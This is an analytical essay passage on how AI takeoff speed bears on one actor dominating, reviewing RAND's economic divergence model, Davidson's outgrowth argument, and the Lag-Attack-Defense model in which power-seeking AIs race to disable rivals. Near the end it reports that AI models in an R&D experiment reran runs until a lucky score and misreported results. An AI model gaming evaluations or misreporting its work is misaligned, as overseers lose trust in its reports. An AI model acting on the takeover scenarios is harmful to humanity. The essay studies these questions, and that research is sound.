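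The United States' four-year lead was not decisive, but a longer one might have been. Martin thinks that if the United States of 1965, with hundreds of intercontinental missiles, had appeared in the world just after the Second World War, it could have dictated any terms it wanted. That would have been a lead of about twenty years, so his judgement fits Kokotajlo's claim that thirty years is enough.

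If progress were ten times faster, the four-year American lead in atomic weapons would correspond to about five months, and if it were a hundred times faster, to about two weeks. The American lead was in a single kind of weapon, so a project five months ahead in every field might do better than the United States did. But if the comparison holds, a leading AI project would need either a longer lead or a weapon against which its rivals had less defence than the Soviet Union had against the atomic bomb.

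## RAND's simulation of a leading and a following economy

A country might also come to dominate others without war, by growing faster. The usual precedent is the Industrial Revolution. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes how most economies grew at similarly slow rates for centuries, until the industrialising ones pulled away. In February 2026, RAND published Tobias Sytsma's mathematical model of when AI would cause two economies to diverge in this way and when the one behind would catch up.

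Sytsma says the leader has a *decisive economic advantage* when its advantages reinforce each other, so that the income gap keeps growing and the follower has no realistic way to close it.

### Four gaps that feed one another

Each of the two economies makes a single kind of good from capital and labour, and AI can do any job that a person can. Sytsma tracks how far ahead the leader is in four respects: technology (*T*), meaning how productive each worker or AI system is; deployment (*D*), meaning how much AI is at work; hardware (*H*), meaning the chips, data centres and power to run it; and other capital (*K*), such as factories. The gap in income per person (*Y*) is

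*Y* = 0.3*K* + 0.7(*T* + *D*)

with *H* in place of *D* when hardware is scarce. Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. Zero means that the two economies are level, 0.69 that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 that it has a hundred times as much.

Three equations describe how the gaps change over time:

d*T*/d*t* = φ + λ₁*T* + β min(*D*, *H*)

d*D*/d*t* = ξ + ρ*T* + λ₂*D* − τ max(*D* − *H*, 0)

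d*H*/d*t* = ψ + μ*Y* + λ₃*H*

| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | Temporary advantages from outside the model, such as better research institutions | 0 to 1 |
| λ₁ | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth: negative if the follower catches up by copying, positive if better AI helps the leader to improve AI | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| β | How much the leader's technology improves because it runs more AI and learns from it | 0 to 1 |
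| ρ | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
| λ₂ | How quickly the deployment gap closes as the follower adopts AI | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much extra hardware the leader's higher income buys | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| λ₃ | How quickly the hardware gap closes as the follower builds its own | −0.37 to −0.10 |

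Limited hardware slows the leader's deployment of AI and also its learning, because AI needs chips to run on before anyone can learn from using it. In the simulation, capital either adjusts immediately to differences in productivity or closes 7 to 12% of the remaining gap each year.

The temporary advantages last for a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fade. The head start is different from lead time, which the model does not track. With a 24-month head start, something outside the model keeps adding to the leader's advantage for two years. At the top of the range, that alone would make the leader's technology about seven times as good as the follower's.

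### Three routes to runaway divergence

Once the head start is over, the gaps either shrink towards zero or grow without limit. They can grow in three ways.

One cause of divergence is an intelligence explosion, which in this model means that λ₁ is positive. If the leader's technology is 10% better than the follower's when the head start ends, and the other feedback loops are left out, a λ₁ of 0.1 makes it only twice as good after 20 years. A λ₁ of 0.5 makes it about three times as good after 5 years and more than a million times as good after 10. The lead grows so quickly because the logarithm of the ratio between the two technology levels grows exponentially, so the difference between their growth rates keeps increasing. Within RAND's parameter ranges, any positive λ₁ leads to divergence eventually, but a small one may take many decades to matter.

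The leader can also pull away through a *deployment flywheel*. It learns from the AI it has in use, the lessons make the AI better, and better AI is worth using more widely. If hardware is plentiful, this produces divergence when

βρ > λ₁λ₂

The left side is the strength of the loop, and the right side reflects how quickly the follower closes the gaps in technology and deployment. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2, β and ρ each need to be only slightly above 0.2. The leader can therefore pull away even while its technology leaks to the follower.

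The last route is reinvestment in hardware. The leader spends its extra income on chips and data centres, which let it run more AI, learn more and earn still more. When hardware is scarce and capital adjusts quickly, the gaps grow if

βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ)

With λ₁ and λ₃ at −0.2 and β at 0.5, μ has to exceed about 0.057. On Sytsma's scale, that means spending nearly 6% of national output on AI infrastructure every year. Global spending on cloud infrastructure was about 0.4% of world output in late 2025, so this route requires a very large increase in spending.

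### What the 4,000 runs found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, each time drawing the uncertain parameters at random from their ranges and simulating 20 years. RAND separately reports the runs in which the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster.

| Head start | Gaps shrink (fast capital) | Gaps shrink (slow capital) | 100-fold gap (fast capital) | 100-fold gap (slow capital) |
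|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

About 20% of runs converge however long the head start is, but a longer head start makes an extreme gap much more likely. The share of runs that converge stays about the same because, in the model's equations, the strength of the feedback loops determines whether a gap grows, while the head start changes only the gap's initial size. In Bostrom's race, by contrast, a long enough lead can decide the outcome by itself.

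The remaining runs diverge without reaching a 100-fold gap. After 20 years, the leader's income in these runs is on average only about 1.3 times the follower's, so the divergence often falls far short of dominance.

The leader reached the 100-fold gap in 2,024 runs. Of these, 1,942 had a positive λ₁, 80 depended on reinvestment in hardware, and only 2 depended on the flywheel. RAND attributes the flywheel's rarity both to the narrow conditions it needs and to hardware shortages, but the shortages look more important. When λ₁ is negative, λ₁λ₂ cannot exceed 0.108 in these simulations, while β and ρ average 0.5 each, so the flywheel condition is easy to meet. But deployment soon requires more hardware than is available, and growth then depends on buying more.

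According to RAND's post introducing the study, the median run with an intelligence explosion took about 10 years to reach the 100-fold gap, compared with about 14.5 years for the median run without one. Some runs with an explosion took only three years.

Sytsma then simulated a follower that waits until the leader is five times as rich before trying to stop it. In the stronger of two policies, the follower slows the leader's AI research and restricts its supply of hardware. At full strength, this prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of those with one. A milder policy, which limits where the leader can sell and use its AI, prevented the gap in 19% of the cases without an explosion and 1% of those with one. When the follower acted early enough, the stronger policy prevented the gap in about a quarter of the cases with an explosion.

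The policy does poorly against an intelligence explosion partly because the simulation limits how much the policy can change. Even at full strength it lowers λ₁ by only 0.06, and λ₁ can be as high as 0.5, so the explosion usually continues. The 93% may be too optimistic, though, because the simulation assumes that a country with a fifth of the leader's income per person can choke off the leader's supplies.

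### How far does this tie speed to dominance?

An intelligence explosion occurred in 96% of the runs with a 100-fold gap. This doesn't by itself show that rapid self-improvement is almost necessary for dominance, because the figure also depends on how often the simulation included an explosion. Sytsma drew λ₁, which is positive in runs with an explosion, uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it should have been positive in about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs. On that estimate, roughly 78% of runs with a positive λ₁ reached the 100-fold gap (1,942 of 2,500), against about 5% of the others (82 of 1,500). RAND gives the counts and the range but not these two percentages, which are the published counts divided by the expected totals.

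That is a strong relationship, but λ₁ is not the speed of AI progress. It measures how strongly the leader's advantage in technology feeds its own growth, which depends on how much of the progress stays with the leader. The formula behind the upper end of its range makes this explicit:

λ₁ ≈ *θ* × *s* × (*m* − 1) × 1.4

Here 1.4 is the present growth rate of AI software, equivalent to its efficiency doubling every six months. The multiplier *m* is how many times faster that progress becomes once AI automates the research. *s* is the share of software progress that matters for technology in general, and *θ* is the share of the speed-up that the leader keeps after losses to copying and leaks.

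Sytsma based *m* on work by Eth and Davidson (2025). In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, they argue that AI could speed up AI research even with a fixed stock of computers. They find that software has probably been improving faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which suggests that automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Sytsma took a speed-up of three to six times from their work and used four. With *s* at a half and *θ* at a quarter, this gives 0.53, which Sytsma rounded down to 0.5.

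If everything the leader discovers spills over to the follower, *θ* is zero. The formula then gives zero whether research runs 4 times or 400 times as fast. A threefold speed-up of which the leader keeps a quarter has the same effect as an elevenfold speed-up of which it keeps 5%. (The leader might still pull away by investing in hardware.)

So *θ* matters as much as the speed-up, but its value of a quarter is an assumption. The evidence RAND cites for its choices is about how much of AI progress comes from software, which bears on *s* but not on how much the leader would keep.

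The model does not include takeoff speed in the sense of economic growth, because it tracks only gaps between the leader and the follower. It therefore treats the following two cases alike. In the first, the follower stagnates while the leader grows by 26% a year. In the second, the follower doubles its output every year while the leader multiplies its own by 2.5. The second takeoff is far faster, but in both cases the leader is about 100 times as rich as the follower after 20 years.

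Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts spillover into a leader–follower model more directly. The model is meant for studying agreements to pause AI development. Its follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, which closes a fixed share of the capability gap each month. If research speeds are constant, the gap settles at

capability gap = (leader's speed − follower's own research speed) / diffusion rate

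In this model, the gap is a difference in points on a capability scale, not a ratio. It widens when research speeds up more than diffusion does. Suppose the leader gains 10 points a month, the follower's own research adds 2, and diffusion closes 10% of the gap each month. The gap settles at 80 points, or eight months of the leader's progress. If all research becomes ten times as fast and diffusion does not, the gap settles at 800 points, but the follower is still eight months behind. If diffusion also becomes ten times as fast, the gap stays at 80 points and the lag falls to about 24 days.

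Diffusion is very strong in Gan's main example, initially supplying 81% of the follower's progress. That figure comes from assuming that the follower is six months behind and would need a year to catch up if the leader stopped, so it is not a measurement either.

The gap can grow forever in Sytsma's model, but not in Gan's simplified case, where a larger gap gives the follower more to copy and this eventually stops the gap from growing. Sytsma accepts that if catch-up were stronger at larger gaps, divergence would be less common, and some of the runaway cases could become very large but stable leads.

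### What the simulation leaves out

Sytsma included only two economies, so the model cannot show how many great powers a takeoff would leave. A third country might sell chips to the follower or ally with it, but the simulation includes neither possibility.

The model also compares countries rather than AI systems. An economy 100 times as rich as its rival might contain several competing AI companies, and then there would be one dominant country but several dominant projects. Because the model assumes that AI always does what its operators want, it leaves out the possibility of an AI system taking control of one or both economies.

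The gap reached 100-fold in 51% of runs, but that figure depends on the ranges RAND chose for its parameters, so it is not the probability of such a gap. RAND says that the strengths of the learning and deployment effects, β and ρ, are "entirely without empirical precedent", and it set both ranges at 0 to 1 to cover many possibilities. The range for λ₁ matters even more. If it had run from −0.3 to 0.3, only half the runs would have included an intelligence explosion, and those explosions would have been weaker on average. The share of runs reaching a 100-fold gap would then probably have been below 42%.

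A large gap in income is not the same as control over the other country. RAND explicitly leaves open whether economic dominance would lead to political or military dominance.

### Could one country outgrow everyone else?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson also considers the rest of the world. Once AI and robots can do all human work, a country can use its output to build more of them, which then produce more output. Davidson expects this to accelerate growth, though he notes that most economists do not.

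As in Bostrom's race, accelerating growth widens the gap if the follower's lag stays the same. Suppose one economy is 50% larger than another and both grow at 3% a year. The leader is about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same growth path, still 14 years apart, until each doubles its output every two years, the leader will be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large.

Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading, other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc must start with more than half of world output to avoid this. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. Davidson thinks the leader in AI could also reach that share, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500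 and 1900, and a similar rise in America's output relative to everyone else's would give it about 70%. But Britain started from 1% and took four centuries, so this is only a loose guide.

A bloc that outgrew the rest might then break up. If 51 of 100 equal members can outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could prevent this, as could a government if the bloc is a single country.

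Davidson is most convinced by the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. American companies would want to sell AI to factories in Germany, for example, because the AI is worth more with machines and workers to direct. German factories would then make the new robots, and others could study them there. Davidson thinks the leader could probably outgrow the world only through a large, coordinated effort to prevent such copying, which would mean forbidding its own companies to make many profitable sales.

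Kokotajlo disagreed in the replies to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*. As in his 2019 essay, he argued that people would copy technology at a human pace even if AI made new discoveries 100 times as fast. Davidson answered that AI should speed up copying as much as invention. But Kokotajlo was thinking of followers without comparable AI, while Davidson imagined Germany using Chinese systems six months behind the American ones.

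Davidson then accepted that even those systems might be too slow. He estimated that in an intelligence explosion like the one in *AI 2027*, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, who also think four times as fast and are much smarter. But he expected software progress to level off eventually, and the follower would then have equally good AI. If building robots and factories still took many years, the follower would have time to catch up.

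Kokotajlo thought the leader could own more than half of the world's useful physical capital before that happened, and that even a small country might manage it. Davidson was less confident that factories could multiply so quickly. They therefore disagreed partly about speed, but the important comparison was between how fast the leader could build and how soon its rivals would have equally good AI.

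Davidson also considered whether a single company could overtake the rest of the world. Suppose a company has a monopoly on advanced AI for nine months and starts with $1 trillion of physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If its capital doubles every month, it ends with $512 trillion and overtakes everyone else. If its capital doubles once a year, which was Davidson's original estimate for the period just after human-level AI, it ends with about $1.7 trillion. He later thought much faster doubling was more plausible, but still thought the company probably would not overtake the rest of the world. Its government would also have strong reasons to intervene.

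Growth must eventually slow, which would give other countries a chance to catch up. Forethought suggests that the leader could make its advantage permanent by claiming resources in space first. Only about a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest would have far more energy than all the others combined.

In an exchange with Davidson among the replies to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace doubted that outgrowing other countries would be enough to dominate them. The American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but the United States cannot make either country obey because both have nuclear weapons. North Korea is a particularly good counterexample because the ratio of American to North Korean output is ten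 times the ratio of incomes per person that RAND used to mark extreme divergence.

Davidson conceded that he had overlooked this. He replied that a country that controlled space would still determine most of the long-run future, and that its technology would probably let it disarm its rivals at some point. Until then, a much poorer country with nuclear weapons could remain independent.

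## A model in which takeoff time drops out: lag, attack and defence

A rival that is poorer or less capable than the leader can stay independent if it finishes its defences before the leader attacks. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe this race in their Lag-Attack-Defense model. In its simplest version, the length of the takeoff has no effect on how many AI systems survive.

"The Polarity Problem", which presents the model, is a draft that the two philosophers wrote during a 2023 fellowship. It seems never to have appeared in a journal. The Center for AI Safety's profile of one of them, *Cameron Kirk-Giannini*, lists no journal for it, though it marks another paper by the pair as published. The philosophers tentatively think that several surviving AIs would be safer for humanity than one. If each AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values, a sole winner would probably not share them, but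 about a tenth of a large group would.

### Four times and one condition

The model describes AI systems that plan, seek power and act on their own goals. The first such AI tries to disable any other that could interfere with it, and the second tries to protect itself before the first disables it.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| TT | Takeoff time | From when an AI comes into existence until it acts on its own and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence |
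| LT | Lag time | From the start of the first AI's takeoff to the start of the second's |
| AT | Attack time | How long an AI needs after its takeoff to plan and carry out an attack |
| DT | Defence time | How long an AI needs after its takeoff to plan and carry out a defence |

An attack permanently disables any AI that has not completed a defence, and always fails against one that has. The simple version also assumes that there are only two AIs and that both know which is ahead. The leading AI always attacks and the other always defends. Each acts once, without seeing the other's choice, and they cannot bargain.

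If the clock starts when the first AI's takeoff begins, its attack comes at TT + AT. The second AI starts LT later and goes through a takeoff of the same length, so it completes its defence at LT + TT + DT. The first AI wins if its attack comes earlier:

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

Takeoff time is on both sides, and subtracting it leaves

AT < LT + DT

One AI wins if attack time is shorter than lag time plus defence time. Otherwise both AIs survive. A one-day takeoff and a ten-year takeoff give the same result if the other three times stay the same, which is why Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call takeoff time "not causally relevant to polarity".

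If defence takes longer than attack, there is one winner even without a lag. Suppose both AIs finish their takeoffs on the same day, an attack takes five days and a defence takes eight. Whichever AI attacks will succeed three days before the other is safe. A lag longer than the attack time also guarantees one winner, because the follower is still in its takeoff when the attack succeeds.

Nobody knows what these times will be, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give two examples in which each time follows a normal distribution. They don't specify the units.

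| Mean lag time | Mean attack time | Mean defence time | Standard deviations (in the same order) | Chance of one winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 3 | 3, 1, 1 | Almost 100% |
| 15 | 30 | 3 | 3, 3, 1 | About 0.3% |

In the first example, lag plus defence is 57 units longer than attack on average, and the standard deviation of that difference is only about 3.3. In the second, lag plus defence is 12 units shorter than attack on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.4, so one winner emerges only if the difference is at least about 2.75 standard deviations above its average.

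The results are so close to certain partly because the examples assume very little uncertainty. If each standard deviation were half the corresponding mean, the chance of one winner would be about 97% in the first example and 24% in the second.

A rougher method requires only beliefs about which times are longer. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine someone who expects a lag of months, but attacks and defences that take days. This person thinks there is a 92% probability that either the lag or the defence takes longer than the attack. The chance of one winner is then at least 92%.

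### Is attack faster than defence?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think attack will probably be faster than defence, although they assume the opposite in both their numerical examples. Their reasons come from cybersecurity, where an attacker needs only one flaw the defender has missed.

Suppose a system has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random. The defender is safe only if both find the same flaw, which has a 1% chance. If each side finds 99 at random, the defender's chance of being safe is still 1%, because both sides must miss the same flaw. A defender that finds all 100 is safe. More effort on both sides may therefore favour the attacker for a long time before it favours the defender.

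But the two sides may not search at random. If they use the same AI model, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and the defender can fix them if it gets the model first. Mosk (2026) studied such a case in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* Project Glasswing gave a few large American technology firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that finds software flaws. Those firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian firms without access, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

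Attackers exploited about as many flaws as before, so the extra disclosures did not help them, but they did no worse either. The restricted release also put firms in other countries at a disadvantage. In a race between AI projects, the follower could easily be the one without access.

*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents attacked and defended computer systems in 23 contests. The defenders patched 54.3% of the vulnerabilities, while the attackers gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. The difference between these rates was no longer statistically significant when a successful defence also had to keep the system available and prevent every intrusion. That stricter standard is closer to the Lag-Attack-Defense model, in which a completed defence stops every attack.

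The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. It notes that defenders in critical sectors have trouble adopting AI tools because there are no standard ways to assure the tools' quality, an obstacle that does not hold attackers back. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) suggests that AI may restore the balance in the long run, but adds that attackers can trick the AI systems that defenders use.

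All of this evidence is about hacking. Defences against an AI that attacked with drones or a disease might take years to build, so whether AT < DT holds could depend on the kind of attack.

### Choice, uncertainty and more rivals

The leader in the simple model attacks whether or not it expects to win. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let each AI choose the action with the highest expected value for its goals. The leader attacks if

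*pW* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *N*

Here *p* is the leader's estimate of its chance of winning, and *W*, *F* and *N* are the values it places on winning, on attacking and failing, and on not attacking. If these values are 100, 0 and 50, the leader attacks only if it thinks its chance is above 50%. If *F* is 45 instead, so that a failed attack is nearly as good as no attack, a chance of just over 9% is enough.

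Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that the follower will almost always defend, because even a very slow attack would succeed against an AI that did not, and a successful attack is just as bad for an AI that did not defend itself as for one that did. They conclude that the leader will usually attack unless a failed attack carries a substantial penalty. Retaliation or a loss of trade would make failure more costly, so several survivors would become more likely.

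In their view, letting either AI attack changes little. Because the follower starts late, its attack on a leader that is preparing a defence succeeds only if AT + LT < DT. If the leader is preparing an attack instead, the follower will probably lose before it can carry out its own.

An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has more reason to defend. Suppose it knows the lag is six months but thinks it is equally likely to be the leader or the follower. An attack takes three months and a defence takes four. If the AI is ahead, its attack comes seven months before its rival completes a defence. If it is behind, its attack comes five months too late, and its rival may disable it first. Attacking a rival that defends therefore has only a 50% chance of success, so this uncertainty makes it more likely that several AIs survive.

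Adding more AIs has the same effect, because a sole winner has to defeat all of them. A leader with a 90% chance against each of five rivals has only a 59% chance of beating all five, if the results are independent. It also has to divide its resources among the attacks, and having more projects tends to shorten the lag between one and the next. But if all five rivals have the same software flaw, the results aren't independent, and a leader that can defeat one can probably defeat them all. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect greater variety among AIs to lengthen attack time.

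Extra rivals might also mean more attackers. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) had language-model agents play war games. More than one agent attacked at the same time in 27 of the 52 two-player wars and in 51 of the 65 wars with more players. This is only weak evidence that extra rivals make AIs more aggressive, because attacks are more likely to coincide when there are more players.

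### How speed can return

Takeoff time cancels only if both AIs take equally long. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention that this might be false, for example if safety requirements make one AI slightly less capable. They describe the necessary changes as relatively minimal. But if the leader's takeoff takes TT₁ and the follower's takes TT₂, the condition for one winner becomes

AT < LT + DT + (TT₂ − TT₁)

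A follower that copies the leader's methods may well take off faster. Suppose its takeoff starts six months after the leader's and takes 25% less time, and that it needs one month for a defence while the leader needs three for an attack.

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's takeoff | 24 months | 4 weeks |
| Follower's takeoff | 18 months | 3 weeks |
| Follower's remaining lag when the leader finishes | None | Almost 6 months |
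| Follower completes its defence after | 1 month | Almost 7 months |
| Leader attacks after | 3 months | 3 months |
| Result | Both survive | One winner |

The last three times in the table are measured from the end of the leader's takeoff. The follower saves the same proportion of its time in both cases, but that is six months in the slow takeoff and only a week in the fast one. This larger saving is the usual reason given for thinking that a slow takeoff lets rivals catch up, and the assumption of equal takeoff times excludes it.

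The effect reverses if the follower takes 25% longer than the leader to complete takeoff. The follower then falls another six months behind during the slow takeoff but only one more week during the fast one, so the slow takeoff is more likely to end with a single winner.

Takeoff time can also change whom the leader has to defeat. In the first numerical example, the second AI's takeoff begins 60 units after the first's. If a takeoff lasts 100 units, the second AI already exists by the time the leader attacks. If it lasts only 10, the leader can attack at time 16, before the second AI exists, and would have to stop the people building it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a conflict with humans would be much more like a conventional war, which their model does not naturally describe.

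Takeoff also means something different in this model than in Bostrom's work. It can end well before superintelligence, as soon as an AI acts on its own and can attack or defend. Most people would count continued rapid improvement after that point as part of a fast takeoff, but in the model it shortens attack and defence times instead.

Changing attack and defence times while the lag stays fixed can change the number of winners. In another example from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, attack takes 100, defence takes 50 and the lag is 51. There is one winner because attack takes less time than the lag and defence combined (101). If a shortage of resources lengthens attack and defence by half, to 150 and 75, both AIs survive because attack now takes longer than the lag and defence combined (126). Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the example to argue for limiting AIs' access to resources. Conversely,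 if AIs become capable enough to attack and defend faster while the lag stays at 51, the number of survivors can fall from two to one.

If the lag, attack and defence all shrink by the same factor, the result stays the same. *The Manhattan Trap*, a 2025 paper on racing to build superintelligence, argues that a superintelligent AI would give a state a decisive military advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast. In the model, that would make sense if the growth shortened attacks much more than it shortened the lag.

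AI might also speed up attack and defence by different amounts. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models a system that stays secure only if defenders both discover and patch flaws faster than attacks grow. In its numerical example, AI speeds up patching, but discovery becomes the bottleneck and the expected number of exploits goes from finite to unlimited.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that if AI capability improves in unpredictable jumps, a long time may pass between the first AI to make a jump and the second. A takeoff that is fast in this sense can affect the model's result by lengthening the lag, even though the takeoff's length in calendar time cancels out.

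The model also excludes speed by making attacks all or nothing. A follower with a completed defence is safe however much more capable the leader is. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest replacing this rule with a probability, and one of the formulas they consider is

leader's chance of winning = *C*₁^*m* / (*C*₁^*m* + *C*₂^*m*)

Here *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the computing power that the leader and the follower spend on the conflict, and *m* measures how strongly an advantage in computing power affects the result. The paper concedes that the number of winners could then depend on the shape of the takeoff, as Bostrom claimed.

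Recent progress in hacking shows how the growth rate would matter. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI models can complete on their own. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, its estimate of how long this length takes to double fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, and two later models were well above both trends. A leader six months ahead would be about 1.7 times as capable as the follower at the first rate and about 2.4 times at the second. With task length in place of computing power and *m* set to 1, the leader's chance of winning rises from 63% to 71%, although the lag is the same.

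### Bargaining and its failures

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the AIs can't make a deal, even though a deal could spare both the damage of a war. They rely on the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that rational opponents may fight if they have private information and reasons to lie about it, or if neither can trust the other to keep a promise.

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies Fearon's theory of war to humans and AI. If a war would destroy a fifth of the total and each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects to get 56% of the original total by fighting, and no deal can give them both that much.

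Goldstein thinks such disagreements about who would win are especially likely between humans and AI, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure and there are no past wars to learn from. Both reasons also apply to a war between AIs.

This creates a problem for the recommendation in "The Polarity Problem" to keep AIs uncertain about their rivals' capabilities. Uncertainty discourages attacks by AIs that cannot bargain, but it could prevent a deal between AIs that can. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge in a note that their advice depends on ruling out bargains.

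They also think the follower has no reason to make concessions, because the leader would still gain by attacking later. They say the leader's chance of winning stays constant or rises if capability grows at least linearly. That is true if the chance depends on the difference between the two AIs' capabilities. But if it depends on the ratio, as in the formula above, the leader's chance falls under linear growth. With a six-month lag, the leader is 2.5 times as capable as the follower after ten months, but only about 1.1 times as capable after five years. Only growth faster than exponential would raise the ratio.

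Takeoff speed therefore affects whether a bargain can last. Goldstein cites research suggesting that rapid shifts in power make war more likely, because the declining side has less time to strengthen itself, find allies or reach an agreement. Fearon argued that rational opponents may still be able to bargain reliably if power shifts continuously. A sudden shift gives the declining side more reason to strike first, as Israel did in 1981 when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor.

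A leader could try to prevent this by promising not to use its advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers whether the United States could make such a promise credible. Doing so would be difficult if rivals were very confident that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and that it wanted to use this advantage against them, but easier if they were unsure.

AIs might be able to verify commitments in ways that governments cannot. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that they could use interpretability tools, which examine what is happening inside an AI. If such a commitment held, both AIs could survive even when the leader's attack would have succeeded. But they would need the tools before the leader was ready to attack, and a fast takeoff might not leave enough time to develop them.

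In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, if both AIs spend equally long in takeoff, that time alone makes no difference to the number of winners. The model is therefore a good argument against the claim that a short takeoff must produce one winner. An argument linking speed to the number of winners needs to explain what else speed changes, such as how much the follower catches up during takeoff or how quickly the leader can attack afterwards.

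## The frontier AI developers of 2025 and 2026

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein had to assume how far the second AI is behind the first, but researchers can measure this gap for the AI models that companies sell today. Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It sets the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150.

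Speed here means the number of points the best models gain in a calendar year. If a follower is on the same path as the leader, then

capability gap = points gained per month × lead time in months

This is the earlier formula for the gap, rewritten for a scale on which steady progress adds points instead of multiplying capability.

Suppose the leader gains 1.25 points a month and the follower is four months behind, a gap of 5 points. If progress becomes twice as fast and the follower stays four months behind, the gap grows to 10 points, which is what we should see if faster progress favours the leader. If the leader's advances also spread twice as fast, the follower is only two months behind and the gap stays at 5 points.

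### Has AI progress sped up?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the index have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The pace rose from about 15 points a year to about 29, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report.

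In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR guesses that AI now causes about 80% of this acceleration. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR relied on.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers for the pace of progress to double. Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more computing power for training. If each contributes half and only the algorithms speed up, they must improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2). Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling that pace takes nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this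 to about ten times because faster research uses up the easiest improvements sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI speeds up their work about 12 times.

By this calculation, a tenfold advantage in labour gives a developer only about a twofold advantage in overall speed. A shortage of computing power for experiments would therefore slow a leader that tried to pull away through automation alone. However, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

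The AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward mainly because of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI is progressing 1.7 times as fast as it used to, which is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of this below 4%. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

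Epoch's own experiment had much less impressive results. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each got 3,000 hours of AI chip time to invent a new training technique (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch compared their methods with a technique that human researchers had published after the models' training data ended. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Sol's achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Both models also reran almost identical experiments until they got a better score by chance, and gave misleading accounts of their results.

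These findings are compatible. AI can speed up researchers a great deal by writing their code and running their experiments while it is still poor at deciding what to try. METR's estimate is also about well-specified tasks, which are easier for AI than open-ended research. Anthropic's staff have internal models that Epoch could not test. The experiment is good evidence against full automation in 2026, but weak evidence about how much faster people work with AI's help.

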